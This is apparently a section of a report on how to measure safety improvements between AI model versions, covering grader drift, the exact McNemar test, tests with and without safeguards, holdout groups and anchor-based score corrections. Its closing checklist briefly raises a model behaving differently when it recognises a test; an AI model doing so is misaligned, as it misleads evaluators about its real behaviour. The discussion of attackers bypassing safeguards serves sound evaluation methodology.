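An erratic grader remains imprecise even when all the tests run on the same day. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) repeatedly sent identical ranking requests to models on shared servers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the rankings agreed at 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 on different days, so most of the instability was noise, not drift. The task was unusually hard because the grader gave many of the solutions almost identical scores. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server with software designed for repeatable results, it was more stable, but only while the server was lightly used. Heavy use raised disagreement 8.4-fold, which is another reason to mix the two versions' requests at random.

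Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their requests would have revealed the problem before the main study. A developer can run a similar pilot by grading a few hundred replies twice before the comparison starts.

### The exact paired McNemar test

When two model versions answer the same prompts, the analyst can compare them prompt by prompt. OpenAI did this in its May 2026 system card, using an exact paired McNemar test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. The test uses only the prompts on which the two versions got different grades.

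Suppose a developer tries an old and a new version on 200 prompts:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 167 | 3 |
| Old version unsafe | 12 | 18 |

The old version fails on 30 prompts (15%) and the new one on 21 (10.5%). They get the same grade on 185 prompts, which provide no evidence about which version is safer. Of the other 15, the new version does better on 12 and the old one on 3.

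If the versions were equally safe, each of these 15 prompts would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The probability of 3 or fewer heads in 15 tosses is

(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 = 1.8%.

Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of 0.035. The test is called exact because it calculates these probabilities directly instead of approximating them. An ordinary test that treated the two sets of replies as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.18, because it would not account for some prompts being hard for both versions.

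In OpenAI's card, GPT-5.5 Instant scored significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore (down 16.4 points) and sexual content (down 5.1). The hate score fell by 7.7 points, more than the sexual content score, but that change was not significant. The hate test may have included fewer conversations, or the two models may have disagreed more often in both directions. OpenAI describes the models as comparable wherever the test found no significant difference, but that is too strong because a small test can easily miss a real change. Publishing the number of disagreements in each direction would let readers calculate how large a change the test could have missed.

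A small p-value also does not rule out drift. If OpenAI had graded one model's replies in March and the other's in May, a change in the grader could have produced a highly significant result on the same test.

### Reporting results with and without mitigations

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test each model with and without its safeguards, mainly because of the risk of misuse. Results without safeguards indicate how much harm an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model, while results with safeguards indicate how well the safeguards work. If the developer runs both tests at the same time, the model without safeguards also serves as a concurrent control.

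In early 2025, few developers reported test results both with and without mitigations. Bowen and colleagues found detailed results of both kinds in OpenAI's report on its o1 model. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards in place. Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version still refused. The second draft of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act asked for a comparison of risk with and without mitigations.

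A filter is easy to switch off, but safety training may be part of the same process that makes a model useful, so an unprotected version may never have existed. The developer then has to create a "helpful-only" model that does not refuse requests. Comparing it with the released model measures the combined effect of all the safety training, plus any side effects of creating the helpful-only version. To measure the effect of the latest update alone, the developer needs the previous version as the control.

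Researchers also have to give both versions the same test. Bowen and colleagues had no access to unprotected models, so they estimated four models' knowledge from multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then measured how often the models complied with 39 openly dangerous questions. GPT-4o complied about half the time, and the other three complied 10% to 15% of the time. Because the first test measures knowledge and the second measures compliance, the difference between the two scores does not measure the effect of the safeguards.

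One objection is that a developer needs only one convincing argument that a model is safe. If the unprotected model can't help with a dangerous task, it may not matter how often the protected one refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates still indicate whether the safeguards would work on a more capable successor. Another objection is that a helpful-only model is dangerous if stolen. Bowen and colleagues recommend restricting access to such models and sharing sensitive results confidentially with government institutes.

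### Randomising users and keeping a holdout group

A randomised A/B test can measure how a mitigation performs on what users ask today, which a fixed set of prompts can't do. After release, the developer can continue the comparison by keeping a small holdout group on the old version. Both groups experience the same news events, product changes and new attack methods, so the comparison isn't biased by drift in users and attackers, or in the grader if the same one scores both groups. Some effects can still spread between the groups, for example when an attacker practises on one version and uses the result on the other.

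The drawback is that the holdout group goes without a safety fix. Suppose a service handles 100,000 sensitive conversations a month, and that the old version responds badly in 4% of them and the new version in 2%.

| Share kept on the old version | Additional bad responses in a month | 95% interval for the 2-point improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 1.1 to 2.9 points |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1.8 to 2.2 points |

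A small holdout group can confirm the improvement with a fraction of the harm. Forty bad responses to people in distress are still a serious harm, especially if those people never agreed to be in an experiment. The case for a holdout is strongest when the developer doesn't know whether the fix works, since updates sometimes make a model worse. It weakens as evidence comes in, so the developer should decide beforehand when to end the experiment. Withholding a patch for an attack that already works would be hard to defend, and the developer can test such a patch on stored prompts instead.

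Another option is to give every user the new version while the old one writes replies in the background. The grader can then compare both versions' replies to the same real messages without exposing users to the old version's replies. However, each conversation continues from the new version's reply, so this method can't measure harm that builds up over a long exchange with the old version.

An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release new technology in stages anyway, which gives researchers an inexpensive comparison group. The comparison is most reliable if the company randomly chooses who gets the new version first.

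The analyst still has to compare the versions within each stage. In the next example, the new version is no safer than the old one, but sensitive conversations become milder in the second week, when most users switch to the new version. The figures are counts of bad responses.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 220 of 10,000 (2.2%) |
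| Old version | 360 of 9,000 (4%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 380 of 10,000 (3.8%) |

In the combined figures, the useless update appears to reduce bad responses by 42%. This bias comes from the changing allocation ratio, and it also affects clinical trials.

### Rescoring saved outputs

Outside researchers often can't rerun the old system. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how language models choose which startups to invest in, then tried to repeat the test a year later. Providers had retired two of the four models from September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its bias towards founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but gave less than promised in both cases Facchini could check.

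If researchers saved the old model's replies, they can send the same prompts to the new model and grade both sets of replies with today's grader. This removes grader drift. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing model outputs with their scoring dates so that others can regrade them. They advise treating older scores as outdated if the outputs are not available.

Rescoring leaves several problems uncorrected:

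- The old replies show how the model handled last year's attacks, and nobody can find out how it would have handled this year's.
- If the prompts are public, the new model may have seen them in training.
- The old model may have had different hidden instructions, filters or limits on answer length.
- In a long conversation, the user's saved messages are responses to the old model. They may make no sense after the new model's replies.

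### Correcting an old score with an anchor

Sometimes only the old score survives. A developer can then borrow the correction used in platform trials, where another treatment arm provides an estimate of the drift. The equivalent here is an anchor, a model tested on both occasions:

updated baseline = old score + (anchor's score now − anchor's score then).

If an old model scored 70% and the anchor model's score has since risen from 80% to 85%, the updated baseline is 75%. This correction can account for changes in the grader and the test questions, but it assumes those changes affected both models by the same amount (the equal-trend assumption).

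OpenAI's system cards from March and May 2026 allow a check of this assumption because both include scores for three of the same models. OpenAI did not publish such a check, so the changes below were calculated for this report from its scores for nonviolent illicit behaviour. Between the two cards, these scores rose by 25.1 points for GPT-5.1 Instant, 11.5 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.6 for GPT-5.3 Instant.

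The calculation treats one model's May score as missing and predicts it from that model's March score, using another model as the anchor. On the percentage-point scale, it adds the anchor's change to the March score. On the log-odds scale, it multiplies the model's March odds of a safe response by the ratio of the anchor's May odds to its March odds. A positive error means the prediction was too high.

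| Missing score | Anchor | Error with no correction | Error, percentage points | Error, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | −25.1 | −13.6 | −3.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.3 | −25.1 | −24.5 | −23.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | −11.5 | +13.6 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | −11.5 | −10.9 | −10.3 |
| GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.1 | −0.6 | +24.5 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | −0.6 | +10.9 | +5.0 |

Adding percentage points raises the average error from 12.4 points with no correction to 16.3, and gives three impossible predictions above 100%. The log-odds version lowers the average error to 8.2 points, but the assumption of equal trends fails on this scale too. The odds of a safe response rose by a factor of 5.1 for GPT-5.1, 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and only 1.1 for GPT-5.3. Chance could explain the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 unless the test had well over 1,000 conversations, but it is unlikely to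 explain the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 if the test had more than about 70. Both limits are rough because they treat the scores as independent.

One anchor can therefore mislead, and so can two that roughly agree. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 changed by similar factors, but their changes are poor predictors of the change in GPT-5.3. In May, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant. Against a baseline corrected on the log-odds scale, it would have appeared 2.0 or 2.7 points lower, depending on the anchor. On graphic violence, the scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 fell by 4.5 and 8.6 points, while the score for GPT-5.3 rose by 8.6.

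These are only two categories from one developer, and the changes in nonviolent illicit behaviour were unusually large. An anchor may work better when the drift is small and has a known cause. But if several anchors disagree, the developer has good reason not to publish a corrected comparison.

### Anchors for the grader

An anchor can also be a fixed set of texts that the old and new graders both score. Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 grader calls on such texts to decide what to do when a new grader arrives:

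1. If the new grader gives most texts the same score, don't use it.
2. If it ranks the texts differently, beyond the variation between two runs of one grader, rescore everything or keep the old grader.
3. If it is only stricter or more lenient overall, convert the old scores.

Converting scores from one grader's scale to another's can reduce the problem without solving it. Zhang and Yang had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 grade research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchor texts, but by 0.73 on a larger set. The two graders disagreed on pass or fail for 33% of the larger set, and conversion based on the anchors reduced this to 19%.

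Anchors are also useful for continuous monitoring. When a live product's safety score falls, the product may have become worse or the grader may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this by having the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of texts with human labels. A change in the product can't affect the scores for those texts, so if those scores move away from the human labels, the grader has changed.

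Li tested the method on a real change of grader, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchor texts and one anchor check for every five new items, the monitor detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The more thorough version cost about 64% as much as having the expensive grader score every item.

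Li's method also accounts for how many times the monitor checks the data. On the first dataset, an ordinary significance test repeated after every observation raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with no change.

People's standards also change, and every human label contains some error. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) proves that when researchers place new models on a scale built from past human comparisons, more grader data can't remove the uncertainty in that scale.

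### Control sets and drift-audit records

The same problem arises each time a public benchmark adds a model. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that the organisers keep a control set of texts and rescore it each time. If the scores change, the organisers should rescore every earlier model. If they can't rescore one, they should mark its results as outdated or remove them.

Rescoring a control set of texts costs little while the scores stay the same, but a full rescoring can be expensive if they change. The organisers also need to compare scores text by text, because increases and decreases can cancel out in the average. If the grader is a language model, they need to allow for chance variation in its scores. A control set also can't detect changes in the models being tested.

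For research papers that depend on hosted models, *Position*, a paper at ICML in 2026, proposes that the conference require a drift-audit record with three parts:

- a small set of probes, for example to check that the model still follows a required format or refuses a certain request
- a machine-readable record of how the researchers obtained their results
- a script that lets others rerun the probes at limited cost

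The paper predicts that such records would make results easier to replicate and help researchers find out why a result stops reproducing. It also recommends that providers publish machine-readable lists of changes.

The main objection to probes is that they detect drift without correcting it. A model can also pass a few format and refusal checks after its behaviour on other dangerous requests has changed, and a rerun script is useless once the provider retires the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes that companies test updates to hosted models before accepting them, lists further difficulties that apply here: choosing the tests, allowing for random variation, setting the thresholds, finding the cause of a change and paying for the computing.

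The one-token check from Chauvin and colleagues can keep computing needs low where it works. It could also support Facchini's proposal to repeat an audit whenever the model changes. New York City currently accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, even if the model changes in that time. Facchini also wants every response from a hosted model to identify the version that produced it, so that researchers would not have to guess when a change occurred.

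### Questions to ask about a claimed safety gain

- When did the developer measure the old and new versions, and were both dates close together?
- Did the same version of the grader, with the same instructions, score both?
- Did both versions get the same prompts, tools, hidden instructions and filters?
- Who chose the prompts, and did they choose them because the old version had failed on them?
- If the figures come from real users, did the developer assign users to the versions at random over the same period?
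- Did attackers have equal time and resources against each version?
- How many responses did the developer test, and what were the two failure rates behind any percentage reduction?
- If the baseline is an old score, did the developer rescore the saved outputs, or correct the score with more than one anchor?
- Did the developer check whether either version behaves differently when it recognises a test?
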